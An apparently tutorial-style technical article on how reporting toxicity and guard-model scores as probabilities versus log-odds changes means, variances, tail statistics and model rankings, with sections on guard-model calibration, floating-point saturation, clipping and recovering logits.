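# Probability or log-odds: how the scale of a classifier's scores changes the mean and tail statistics of language model outputs

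## Classifier scores, log-odds and the statistics computed from them

Toxicity classifiers take a piece of text and return a number between 0 and 1, which their makers describe as the probability that the text is toxic. Guard models score requests and answers for harmfulness in the same way. Researchers use both to evaluate language models, because a single evaluation may produce tens of thousands of outputs, too many to label by hand. The evaluator samples outputs from the model, scores each one with the classifier, and reports one number for the whole batch, such as the average score.

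Each probability can also be expressed as a logit, the logarithm of its odds, which can take any real value. An evaluator can compute the average, the spread or a worst-case figure from the logits instead of the probabilities. The conversion preserves the information about each output, but it can change the summary of many outputs, sometimes enough to reverse which of two models looks worse.

### From many outputs to one number

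Much later work follows the method that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, cut each in half, and had several language models continue the first halves. They scored 25 continuations per prompt with the Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Their "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Their "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 0.51 and the toxicity probability was 0.48.

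Evaluators still work this way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) sampled one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 and reported a safety rate, the share of outputs with a Perspective score below 0.5. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored 0.5 or higher. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which proposes a way to remove toxicity from models, uses Detoxify scores of ten-token continuations in its evaluation. Detoxify is an open-source classifier trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions.

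Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and named Detoxify as the most used open alternative. More of this work will probably move to such alternatives soon, because Perspective shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### The sigmoid and the logit

A neural classifier with two classes typically computes a raw value x first, which can be any real number, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

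p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Detoxify works like this, as Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out. The logit undoes the sigmoid:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and its logit is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Language models also produce logits, which are the raw values they assign to each possible next token. These are different from the logit of a classifier's score.

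| Score p | Logit | Slope p(1 − p) | Score after adding one logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.9963 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.9996 |

The third column comes from differentiating the sigmoid:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = [1 / (1 + e^(−x))] × [e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))] = p(1 − p)

The slope of the probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A change of one logit therefore moves a score of 0.5 by 23 percentage points and a score of 0.01 by less than two.

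For small scores the factor 1 − p is nearly 1, so the slope is roughly p, and adding a constant to the logit multiplies the probability by a constant. Zhou relied on this when he chose 0.10 as the largest difference between two models' mean logits that he could ignore. Near p = 0.003, where his models' average scores lay, adding 0.10 to the logit raises the probability by about a tenth, to 0.0033. At p = 0.5 it raises the probability by only a twentieth, to 0.525, but the absolute increase is about eighty times larger.

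The slope of the logit is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so it stretches differences between probabilities most near 0 and 1. The scores 0.001 and 0.005 differ by 0.004 and lie 1.6 logits apart. The scores 0.500 and 0.504 also differ by 0.004 but lie only 0.016 logits apart. An average of probabilities therefore changes little if a harmless-looking output scores 0.005 instead of 0.001, while an average of logits gives that difference a hundred times the weight of an equal difference in the middle of the scale. Whether that extra weight is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

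### The summary statistics

The table below defines the summaries that evaluators compute from a set of scores. Its last column shows whether someone who knows only a statistic's value on the probability scale can work out its value on the logit scale.

| Statistic | Definition | Carries over to logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by their number | No |
| Variance | Average squared distance of the scores from their mean | No |
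| Quantile at level α | Smallest value with at least a fraction α of the scores at or below it; the median has α = 0.5 | Yes |
| Share above a threshold t | Fraction of scores greater than t | Yes, if t becomes logit(t) |
| Expected maximum of k samples | Average, over prompts or repeated draws, of the highest of k scores | No |
| TVaR (tail value at risk) at level α | Average of the scores beyond the α-quantile | No |
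| Tail index ξ | A number for how quickly the highest scores thin out: positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one, negative for a tail with a finite upper end | No |
| ROC curve | Share of toxic texts caught against share of harmless texts flagged, as the threshold moves | Yes |

For scores where high means bad, TVaR at level α equals the integral of the quantile function from α to 1, divided by 1 − α. Zhou uses α = 0.9, so TVaR is the average of the worst tenth of the outputs. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, define their metrics so that larger values are better. Their TVaR therefore averages the lowest fraction p of outcomes, and a small value indicates a risky model. Anyone who compares figures from the two papers has to reverse the direction of one of them first.

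Papers also use the same name for different statistics. Gehman and colleagues use "toxicity probability" for a share of prompts, but Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, define it as the average toxicity score in percent. Their figures do not fit this definition. For Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, they list a toxicity probability of 99.50% and an expected maximum of 0.86, but an average cannot exceed the maximum of the same scores. The 99.50% looks more like a share above some threshold. The difference matters because converting scores to logits preserves a share above a threshold, if the threshold is converted too, but not an average.

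### Order survives, distances do not

The logit is a strictly increasing function, so a higher score always has a higher logit. Sorting outputs by probability or by logit therefore gives the same order. Any statistic that depends only on this order is the same on both scales, but one that depends on the distances between scores can change.

Quantiles depend on position in the ranking, so the same output is the median on both scales, and the median logit is the logit of the median score. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general rule for finite lists, which holds for every quantile and every ranked value. For probability distributions, the proof in *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) requires the function to be non-decreasing and continuous from the left. A strictly increasing function that is not continuous from the left can break the rule. The logit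 is increasing and continuous between 0 and 1, so the rule applies to it.

Many statistical packages interpolate when a quantile falls between two scores. Interpolation is a form of averaging, so the resulting quantile can depend on the scale. With just two scores, 0.01 and 0.5, the interpolated median is 0.255 on the probability scale. On the logit scale it is −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. In a large sample, neighbouring scores usually lie close together and the discrepancy vanishes, though it can return at extreme quantiles, where scores are sparse.

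The share of outputs that score above a threshold is the same on both scales if the evaluator converts the threshold along with the scores. A probability threshold of 0.5 becomes 0 in log-odds, and 0.7 becomes 0.85. An evaluator who converts the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.5 has raised it to a probability of 0.62. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a paper on formal guarantees for guard classifiers, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) model the raw values before the sigmoid as a mixture of normal distributions. They convert the threshold to that scale with the logit and calculate the probability that a harmful input scores above it, so they don't need to transform the distribution with the sigmoid.

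The ROC curve combines the results from every possible threshold, so it stays the same too. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *proxymate* (2026) uses this fact to prove that the AUC also stays the same, since a strictly increasing transform never changes which of two scores is higher. A transform that maps different scores to the same value creates ties, and the AUC then depends on how the analyst counts them. Rounding has this effect on real classifiers. For example, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one guard's scores were zero or one.

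The mean, unlike the median, depends on the scale. For three outputs with scores 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, the median is 0.01 on either scale. The mean probability is 0.170, but the mean logit is −3.83, which the sigmoid converts back to 0.021, one eighth as much. The two calculations would agree for every set of scores only if the logit were a straight line, like the conversion from fractions to percentages. Variance also depends on the scale, because it is an average of squared distances.

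The expected maximum depends on the scale only because it is averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, the same continuation has the highest of the 25 scores on both scales; *What Remains OOD?* (2026) includes a short proof of this for image-recognition scores. After averaging, the maximum can't be converted to logits without going back to the individual prompts, and this applies to the expected maximum of 0.51 that Gehman and colleagues report for GPT-2. Their toxicity probability of 0.48, which is based on the same 25 scores per prompt, would also be 0.48 on the logit scale, with 0 as the threshold.

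Like the expected maximum, TVaR can change with the scale. The same outputs make up the worst tenth on both scales, but their average can shift. The tail index depends on the gaps between the highest scores, which the logit stretches the most. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.9 percentage points on the probability scale and by 2.3 on the log-odds scale.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for each score p, a fraction p of the outputs with that score belong to the class. Calibration depends on the population of texts and how they are labelled, so a classifier can be calibrated on one dataset and badly miscalibrated on another.

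Sources disagree about how to interpret Perspective's scores. Gehman and colleagues treated them as probabilities because Jigsaw had fitted them to labelled data with isotonic regression, a standard calibration method. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, unlike any real collection of text. According to Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted in a GitHub question to Detoxify's developers, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The reply described Detoxify's scores as similar probability scores and suggested 0.7 as a starting threshold.

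Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgement. Five people labelled each of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, which were sampled evenly across the range of scores. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority would call the tweet toxic. Adding up raw scores therefore overstates the number of toxic tweets. Fifty tweets with a true probability of 0.2 should contain about ten toxic ones, but fifty raw scores of 0.7 add up to 35. The figure of 0.2 depends on who did the labelling, because the annotators disagreed a good deal (one found 12 toxic tweets in the sample, another 103), but all five judged the tweets much less toxic than the raw scores implied.

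The fitted curve that turns 0.7 into 0.2 is an increasing transform. As long as it creates no ties, it changes every mean but not the ranking or the AUC of 0.899. A good AUC is therefore no evidence of calibration. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) makes this point about all metrics based on the ROC curve.

Miscalibration is common in newer systems too. Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were more accurate than their predecessors but gave confidences that did not match true probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, for current guard models. Over seven benchmarks, the error was 12.7 percentage points for Llama Guard 4, 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 16.1 for the largest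 ShieldGemma. The paper also introduces a competing guard, which had an error of 8.8 points.

Converting the scores to logits does not correct such errors. A Perspective score of 0.7 that should be 0.2 becomes a logit of 0.85 that should be −1.39.

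## Why scores pile up near 0 and 1, and how to recover the log-odds

Neural classifiers often give scores much closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies, partly because of how developers train them and read their scores, and partly because of how computers store numbers. A score of 0.9999 may be overconfident, but its log-odds, or logit, is still finite at 9.2. A score that the computer has rounded to exactly 1 has no finite logit, so the evaluator must go back to the classifier's raw output or choose a finite value to replace it.

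### Training pushes logits apart

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. For a toxic training text with raw value x, the loss and its slope are:

loss = −log p = log(1 + e^(−x))

d(loss)/dx = −(1 − p)

The slope of the loss shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero. At a score of 0.99, raising the logit by 1 still cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.004. So even after the classifier gets a text right, training keeps raising the text's logit if it is toxic and lowering it if it is harmless.

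Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this process has no end point for a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly. No finite weights minimise the loss, and the logit of every training example goes to plus or minus infinity. For the examples nearest the boundary, the size of the logit grows only like the logarithm of the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to it.

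The proof assumes plain gradient descent and mostly linear models, so it can't be used to predict how large a guard model's logits will be. Measurements on neural networks are consistent with its result, though. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) found that networks trained with cross-entropy had an average confidence close to 1, which requires large weights in the last layer. Networks trained with the paper's alternative loss had much smaller weights there.

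Developers can also give the logits a finite target through methods such as label smoothing, a common technique that replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, showed that this and similar penalties make logits cluster around a finite value instead of growing without limit. In their notation, the loss under label smoothing with a penalty of weight α is lowest at a logit of log(1/α), so a weight of 0.1 gives a target logit of 2.3, or a score of 0.91. Training on another model's probabilities has a similar effect, because the loss for a target of 0.9 is lowest at a score of 0.9.

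### Reading a score from a verdict token

Many guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". They produce text, so the evaluator has to derive a score from the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, spell out the usual formula, where z is the language model logit of each token:

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

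The probability of the other verdict, 1 − p, has the same denominator with e^(z_safe) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

p / (1 − p) = e^(z_unsafe) / e^(z_safe) = e^(z_unsafe − z_safe)

logit(p) = z_unsafe − z_safe

The log-odds of the score are therefore the difference between the two language model logits. A difference of 5 gives a score of 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

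Some services return log-probabilities instead of language model logits. These work equally well, because a token's log-probability is its language model logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and subtracting one log-probability from the other removes that constant.

The formula holds only if the score is one verdict's share of the two verdicts' combined probability. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, "safe" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.3. The two-token score is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and its logit is 1.79. An evaluator who uses the 0.6 directly gets a logit of 0.41.

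When a classifier has more than two labels, the evaluator first splits them into two groups and adds up the probabilities in each. Qwen3Guard, for example, has the labels Safe, Controversial and Unsafe. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) scored it in two ways in *Iris Content Guard*, once counting Controversial as a violation and once not. The same text gets different log-odds from the two methods because the probability of Controversial moves from one side of the odds to the other.

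Verdict-token scores are prone to saturation because training concentrates on that single token. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guards that use these scores by revealing prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time. The scores of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared, even if the rest of the prompt was harmless. The paper's own guard compares how likely the whole text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, which is already a logit, and it changed more gradually in the same test.

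### Guards that reason first

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The reasoning usually points to a conclusion, so the verdict is nearly settled before the model reaches the verdict token. The probability of that token then mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning, and much less whether the reasoning is right.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) traced this token by token in *Reasoning's Razor*. They cut off the reasoning after each token, appended the beginning of the answer, and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless request, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over all false alarms also rose towards 100%.

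This makes it hard to set a strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues measured recall, the share of harmful texts a guard catches, while allowing false alarms on at most 1% of harmless texts. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, but the remaining errors had scores as extreme as those of correct verdicts.

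*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the July 2026 paper that introduced ResponseGuard, reports an even more extreme case. The three-billion-parameter reasoning guard mentioned earlier, which screens text and images, had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. It kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate was capped at 1%.

Averaging the score over several chains of reasoning would have changed little here. With five chains sampled per text, two chains gave different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. Any split among five verdicts means that at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so fewer than a tenth of the texts can have had a split vote. Averaging would help somewhat more for images, where 7.8% of the verdicts changed.

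ResponseGuard scores a response in a single pass, without reasoning or a verdict token. It turns the request and response into a vector and compares this with two sets of learned reference vectors, one for safe content and one for harmful content. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, divided by 0.2, so each set contributes a value between −5 and 5. The logit is the difference between these two values, so it must lie between −10 and 10, although log-odds in general can take any real value.

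The evidence against reasoning is mixed. On CovidQA, a set of questions for detecting unsupported answers, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised the recall of QwQ-32B from 26.6% to 70.6% at the same 1% limit. Ovalle and colleagues tested current models at different levels of reasoning effort, allowing false alarms on 5% of safe items. From low to highest effort, the share of harmful responses caught fell from 57.2% to 39.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and rose from 39.6% to 48.3% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

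Converting scores to logits doesn't restore lost recall, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The raw logits can help if rounding has tied scores that were originally different, but not if harmless texts received higher logits than harmful ones. Such misranking probably explains most of the lost recall that Ovalle and colleagues found, since they derived their scores from log-probabilities. For instance, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 78.6% of harmful responses at a 10% false-positive limit but only 31.0% at 5%.

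### How overconfident are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Several of the models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average calibration error of any guard was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses.

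*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on the same texts, about half of them harmful. The guards had an average calibration error of 13 points on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. The guards' error is close to the results from 2024, but we can learn little from it about progress since then, because all four guards date from that period.

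Hu also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every logit by one number, the temperature, fitted on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 means that the original scores were overconfident. All six general-purpose models had temperatures above 1, from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correction reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A score of 0.9999, which has a logit of 9.2, becomes 0.74 when the logit is divided by Llama-3.1-8B's temperature and 0.97 when it is divided by OLMo-2-7B's.

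Raw logits from different classifiers are therefore not in the same units. After correction, nine raw logits from Llama-3.1-8B are equivalent to 2.7 from OLMo-2-7B. An evaluator can compare two language models by their mean logits from one classifier, but the size of the gap between them depends on the classifier.

Reasoning does not always make calibration worse. Hu found a calibration error of 10.9 points for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, against 36.8 for the ordinary version. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning alone may not explain the improvement. ResponseGuard, which does not reason, had an error of 4.3 points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. Its developers measured this on benchmarks they chose, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Hu's.

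Calibration error can hide very confident mistakes. The average cross-entropy on test data, also called the negative log-likelihood, exposes them. A wrong verdict with a logit of size 10 costs about 10, and one of size 20 costs about 20, although both scores are almost exactly 0 or 1. The results in *Safety Reconstructed* show how much this matters:

| Guard | Calibration error | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
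|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| NemoGuard | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same calibration error, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high. A classifier that always output 0.5 would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, much better than Llama Guard 4's, but a mean squared error of 0.25, much worse than Llama Guard 4's. A small number of errors with extremely large logits probably explains this. Those errors would also strongly affect any average computed on the logit scale.

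### Where the sigmoid rounds to exactly 0 or 1

Computers store real numbers with a fixed number of significant binary digits. The formats bfloat16 and float16, which are common for running language models, keep 8 and 11 digits. The more precise float32 and float64 keep 24 and 53.

With b digits, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−b). A score rounds up to 1 when it is closer to 1 than to that number, which happens when 1 − p is less than 2^(−b−1). For large x, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−x), so the limit is:

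x ≈ (b + 1) × log 2

| Format | Largest score below 1 | Rounds to 1 above a logit of | Rounds to 0 below a logit of |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.9961 | 6.2 | −93 |
| float16 | 0.9995 | 8.3 | −17 |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 | −104 |
| float64 | 1 − 1.1 × 10^(−16) | 37.4 | −745 |

These limits hold if the computer calculates the sigmoid accurately and rounds only the result. If it rounds at every step of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the denominator rounds to 1 at a smaller x, and the upper limit falls by 0.69, to 16.6 for float32. The lower limits move closer to zero on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero.

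The two ends differ because floating-point formats store a number's order of magnitude separately from its digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers shrink towards 0 but not towards 1. In bfloat16, a score near 0.001 is accurate to within about 0.4%, so its logit is off by no more than about 0.004. Near 1, the two highest scores below 1 have logits of 4.8 and 5.5, with no score in between.

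An evaluator can use this asymmetry by also saving the probability of the "safe" verdict. If "unsafe" has a logit of 20, its probability rounds to 1 in float32, but the probability of "safe" is about 2 × 10^(−9), which float32 can store. Subtracting the logarithm of the "safe" probability from that of the "unsafe" probability recovers the logit of 20. This works only if the program calculated the small probability directly, because subtracting the rounded score from 1 gives 0.

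Low precision may have contributed to the saturation in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, because all its experiments used bfloat16. If the program also stored the final scores in that format, every logit above 6.2 became a score of 1. Rounding is unlikely to explain the scores of 0, which would require logits below −93. ResponseGuard's logits can reach 10, so storing its scores in bfloat16 would also turn every logit above 6.2 into a score of 1.

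Raw logits also lose precision when stored in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits of both verdict tokens fall in that range, their difference can only be a multiple of 0.125, and many outputs will tie. Converting the logits to float32 afterwards does not restore the lost precision.

### Rounded scores, missing tokens and counts

Many datasets store scores with only four decimals. A score recorded as 0.0001 could be anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, a range of 1.1 logits. Near 0.5, the same rounding covers only 0.0004 logits. A recorded 0.0000 means only that the logit was below −9.9, and a recorded 1.0000 that it was above 9.9. Even when the highest recorded scores aren't exactly tied, rounding error can account for most of the gaps between them. The highest scores were nearly identical in Zhou's experiment with Detoxify.

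Services that return log-probabilities often list only the most probable tokens. If "unsafe" is on the list and "safe" is not, the exact log-odds are unknown, but they have a lower limit because "safe" can't be more probable than the last token listed. For example, if "unsafe" has a probability of 0.998 and the last listed token has 0.0001, the log-odds are at least log(0.998/0.0001), or 9.2. Treating the missing probability as zero would make the log-odds infinite.

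Other services don't provide these probabilities at all. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4-mini, for example, and had to use the confidence stated in the model's answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. Such scores take few distinct values, and the highest becomes a probability of exactly 1. Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked texts much like token probabilities did, but its recall at the 1% limit was zero for several datasets because too many texts shared the top values for any threshold to separate them.

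Scores can also be counts. An evaluator may ask a model for a verdict n times and use the share of "unsafe" answers, as Hu did with five answers per text. If k of the n answers are "unsafe", the log-odds are log(k / (n − k)), which is infinite when k is 0 or n. A common correction adds one half to both counts:

corrected logit = log((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

| Result | Uncorrected logit | Corrected logit |
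|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | −∞ | −2.4 |
| 1 of 5 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| 0 of 25 | −∞ | −3.9 |
| 0 of 100 | −∞ | −5.3 |
| 0 of 1,000 | −∞ | −7.6 |

The corrected logit for a count of zero depends mostly on the number of samples. If an evaluator draws 25 samples from one model and 1,000 from another and sees no harmful answers from either, the second model appears 3.7 logits safer, although the extra samples only lower the upper limit on its probability of harm. Comparisons of mean corrected logits should therefore use the same number of samples for each model. Even then, the results depend on the choice to add one half to each count.

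### Why the clipping value matters

When scores of exactly 0 or 1 remain, programmers usually clip them. They choose a small number ε, raise every score below ε to ε, and lower every score above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. All logits are then finite, but the choice of ε determines the logits of the clipped scores.

Suppose 2% of a model's scores are exactly 0. With ε = 10^(−6), each of them gets a logit of −13.8. With ε = 10^(−12), each gets −27.6. If no other score is small enough to be affected, the mean logit changes by:

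0.02 × (27.6 − 13.8) = 0.28

That is almost three times the difference of 0.10 that Zhou was willing to ignore between two models. The mean probability changes by only 0.00000002, and the median doesn't change.

The effect on the spread is larger. If the other 98% of the logits have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the whole set is 2.3 with the first value of ε and 3.6 with the second. Clipping at both ends can leave the mean almost unchanged, because very low and very high logits offset each other, but both increase the spread.

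Even when two models are scored with the same ε, the choice of ε can reverse a close ranking between them. If 2% of one model's scores are zero and 0.5% of the other's, reducing ε from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) changes the gap between their mean logits by 0.21. A smaller ε makes the model with more zeros look safer.

Clipping with a very small ε can also fail without warning. In float32, 1 − 10^(−12) rounds to 1, so clipping at 10^(−12) leaves scores of 1 unchanged and their logits infinite. In float16, 10^(−12) also rounds to 0, so clipping leaves scores of both 0 and 1 unchanged. Converting the scores to float64 before clipping avoids both problems.

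### A procedure for recovering log-odds

1. Save the raw value before the sigmoid, in at least float32. For a guard with verdict tokens, save the language model logits or log-probabilities of all the verdict tokens. Many classifier packages return only the final score, so this may require a small change to the code. If the log-probability of just one class is available, a numerically stable formula can still recover the logit.

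2. If only the scores remain, count how many are exactly 0 and exactly 1, and find out how they were rounded. Rerunning the classifier on the saved texts is usually cheaper than generating new outputs, and it gives the real logits.

3. If rerunning it is impossible, clip the scores at a value that matches their precision. For scores with four decimals, 0.00005 is a reasonable choice, because every recorded zero was originally at or below it. A clip at 10^(−12) would assign those outputs logits of −27.6, far beyond anything the data can support. For counts, add one half instead of clipping.

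4. Report ε and the share of scores clipped at each end, separately for each model.

5. Repeat the analysis with ε ten times and a thousand times smaller. If the ranking of the models or the main conclusion changes, the mean logit is not reliable for these data. The median and the share above a threshold remain usable, provided the clipping does not reach them.

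## Means and variances on the two scales

The mean probability and the mean logit are sensitive to different outputs, so two evaluators with the same scores can disagree about which model is more toxic if one uses probabilities and the other uses logits. They can also disagree about which model is more consistent, how far apart the models are, and whether a safety measure works equally well on both.

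### The mean logit is a geometric mean

Write o = p / (1 − p) for the odds of one score. The mean logit of n scores is an average of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of a product:

mean logit = (log o₁ + … + log oₙ) / n = log [(o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)]

The term in square brackets is the geometric mean of the odds, G. Converting the mean logit back to a probability gives G / (1 + G). For the earlier example with scores of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, G is 0.0216 and the formula gives 0.021, as before.

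By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. A convex function is one whose graph curves upwards. The sigmoid's second derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), is positive below p = 0.5, where the sigmoid is convex, and negative above it. If all the scores are below 0.5, the mean probability is therefore at least as large as the sigmoid of the mean logit, and the two are equal only if all the scores are the same. If all the scores are above 0.5, the mean probability is at most as large as the sigmoid of the mean logit. With scores on both sides of 0.5, either can be larger.

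The size of the gap depends on how widely the logits vary. For small scores p is roughly e^x, where x is the logit. If the logits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

mean probability ≈ e^(μ + s²/2)

so the spread of the logits raises the mean probability even when the mean logit stays the same. The table shows three imaginary models with normally distributed logits. Its last column comes from averaging the sigmoid itself, without the approximation.

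| Model | Mean logit | Standard deviation of logits | Sigmoid of the mean logit | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, low | −6 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 |
| Wide, low | −6 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0142 |
| Narrow, higher | −5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0108 |

The two models with a mean logit of −6 differ by a factor of 3.5 in mean probability. The one with the larger logit variance also has a higher mean probability than the model with a mean logit of −5, so the order of this pair reverses between the two scales. For small scores, the approximation implies that the model with the lower mean logit has the higher mean probability if half the difference in variance exceeds the difference in mean logits. Here half the difference in variance is 1.5 and the difference in mean logits is 1.

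### Two models that swap places

In a more extreme example, the classifier gives 1% of model A's outputs a score of 0.99 and the rest 0.001, while it gives every output from model B a score of 0.005.

| | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.0109 | 0.0050 | A |
| Mean logit | −6.79 | −5.29 | B |
| Sigmoid of the mean logit | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | B |

The high-scoring 1% of model A's outputs contribute 0.0099 of its mean probability of 0.0109, or 91%. If those outputs scored 0.001 like the others, the mean probability would fall to 0.001, but the mean logit would drop by only 0.115. The other 99% mostly affect the mean logit. If their scores fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, the mean probability would fall from 0.0109 to 0.0100, and the mean logit would fall from −6.79 to −9.07.

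Model A's mean probability equals model B's when 0.4% of model A's outputs score 0.99, but their mean logits are equal only when that share is 14%. Between those two shares, model A looks worse than model B by mean probability but better by mean logit. At 14%, model A's mean probability is 0.14, or 28 times model B's.

Comparing mean logits to check that two models are about equally toxic can be misleading. Zhou's margin of 0.10 logits is a small difference if every output shifts by the same amount. But suppose one model scores 0.001 on every output, and another scores 0.99 on 0.8% of its outputs and 0.001 on the rest. Their mean logits differ by 0.092, which is within the margin, but the second model's mean probability is about nine times as high.

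Both rankings of A and B reflect real differences between the models, since statistics that don't depend on the scale also give different rankings. Model B has the higher median, and a random output from B scores higher than a random output from A 99% of the time. But 1% of A's outputs score above 0.5, and none of B's do. Even the average score of the worst tenth of outputs (TVaR) ranks the models differently on the two scales. The mean probability is the natural choice if the scores are calibrated and the evaluator wants the expected share of toxic outputs.

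A third statistic, the logit of the mean probability, is easy to confuse with the mean logit. It is −4.51 for model A and −5.29 for model B. It always ranks models in the same order as the mean probability, because the logit is an increasing function. A paper that reports "log-odds of toxicity" should therefore state whether the average was taken before or after the conversion to log-odds.

### How spread changes with the mean

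The slope of the sigmoid also links the variances on the two scales. Let μ be the mean logit and p its sigmoid. For a logit x close to μ, a straight line with slope p(1 − p) approximates the score:

score ≈ p + p(1 − p)(x − μ)

Adding a constant to a variable does not affect its variance, and multiplying it by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. Therefore

Var(score) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × Var(logit)

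*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear approximation to study a classifier's confidence. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by p gives their relative spread, which is (1 − p) times the standard deviation of the logits. For small scores, 1 − p is close to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.1 logits means the scores vary by about 10% of their size.

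The approximation works well only when the logits vary little. For normally distributed logits around −6, it underestimates the standard deviation of the scores by about 3% when the logits' standard deviation is 0.2, and by more than half when it is 1. Model A's logits have a standard deviation of 1.14, so the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.0013 for its scores. The actual value is 0.098, about 77 times as large, because the approximation's straight line comes nowhere near the score of 0.99.

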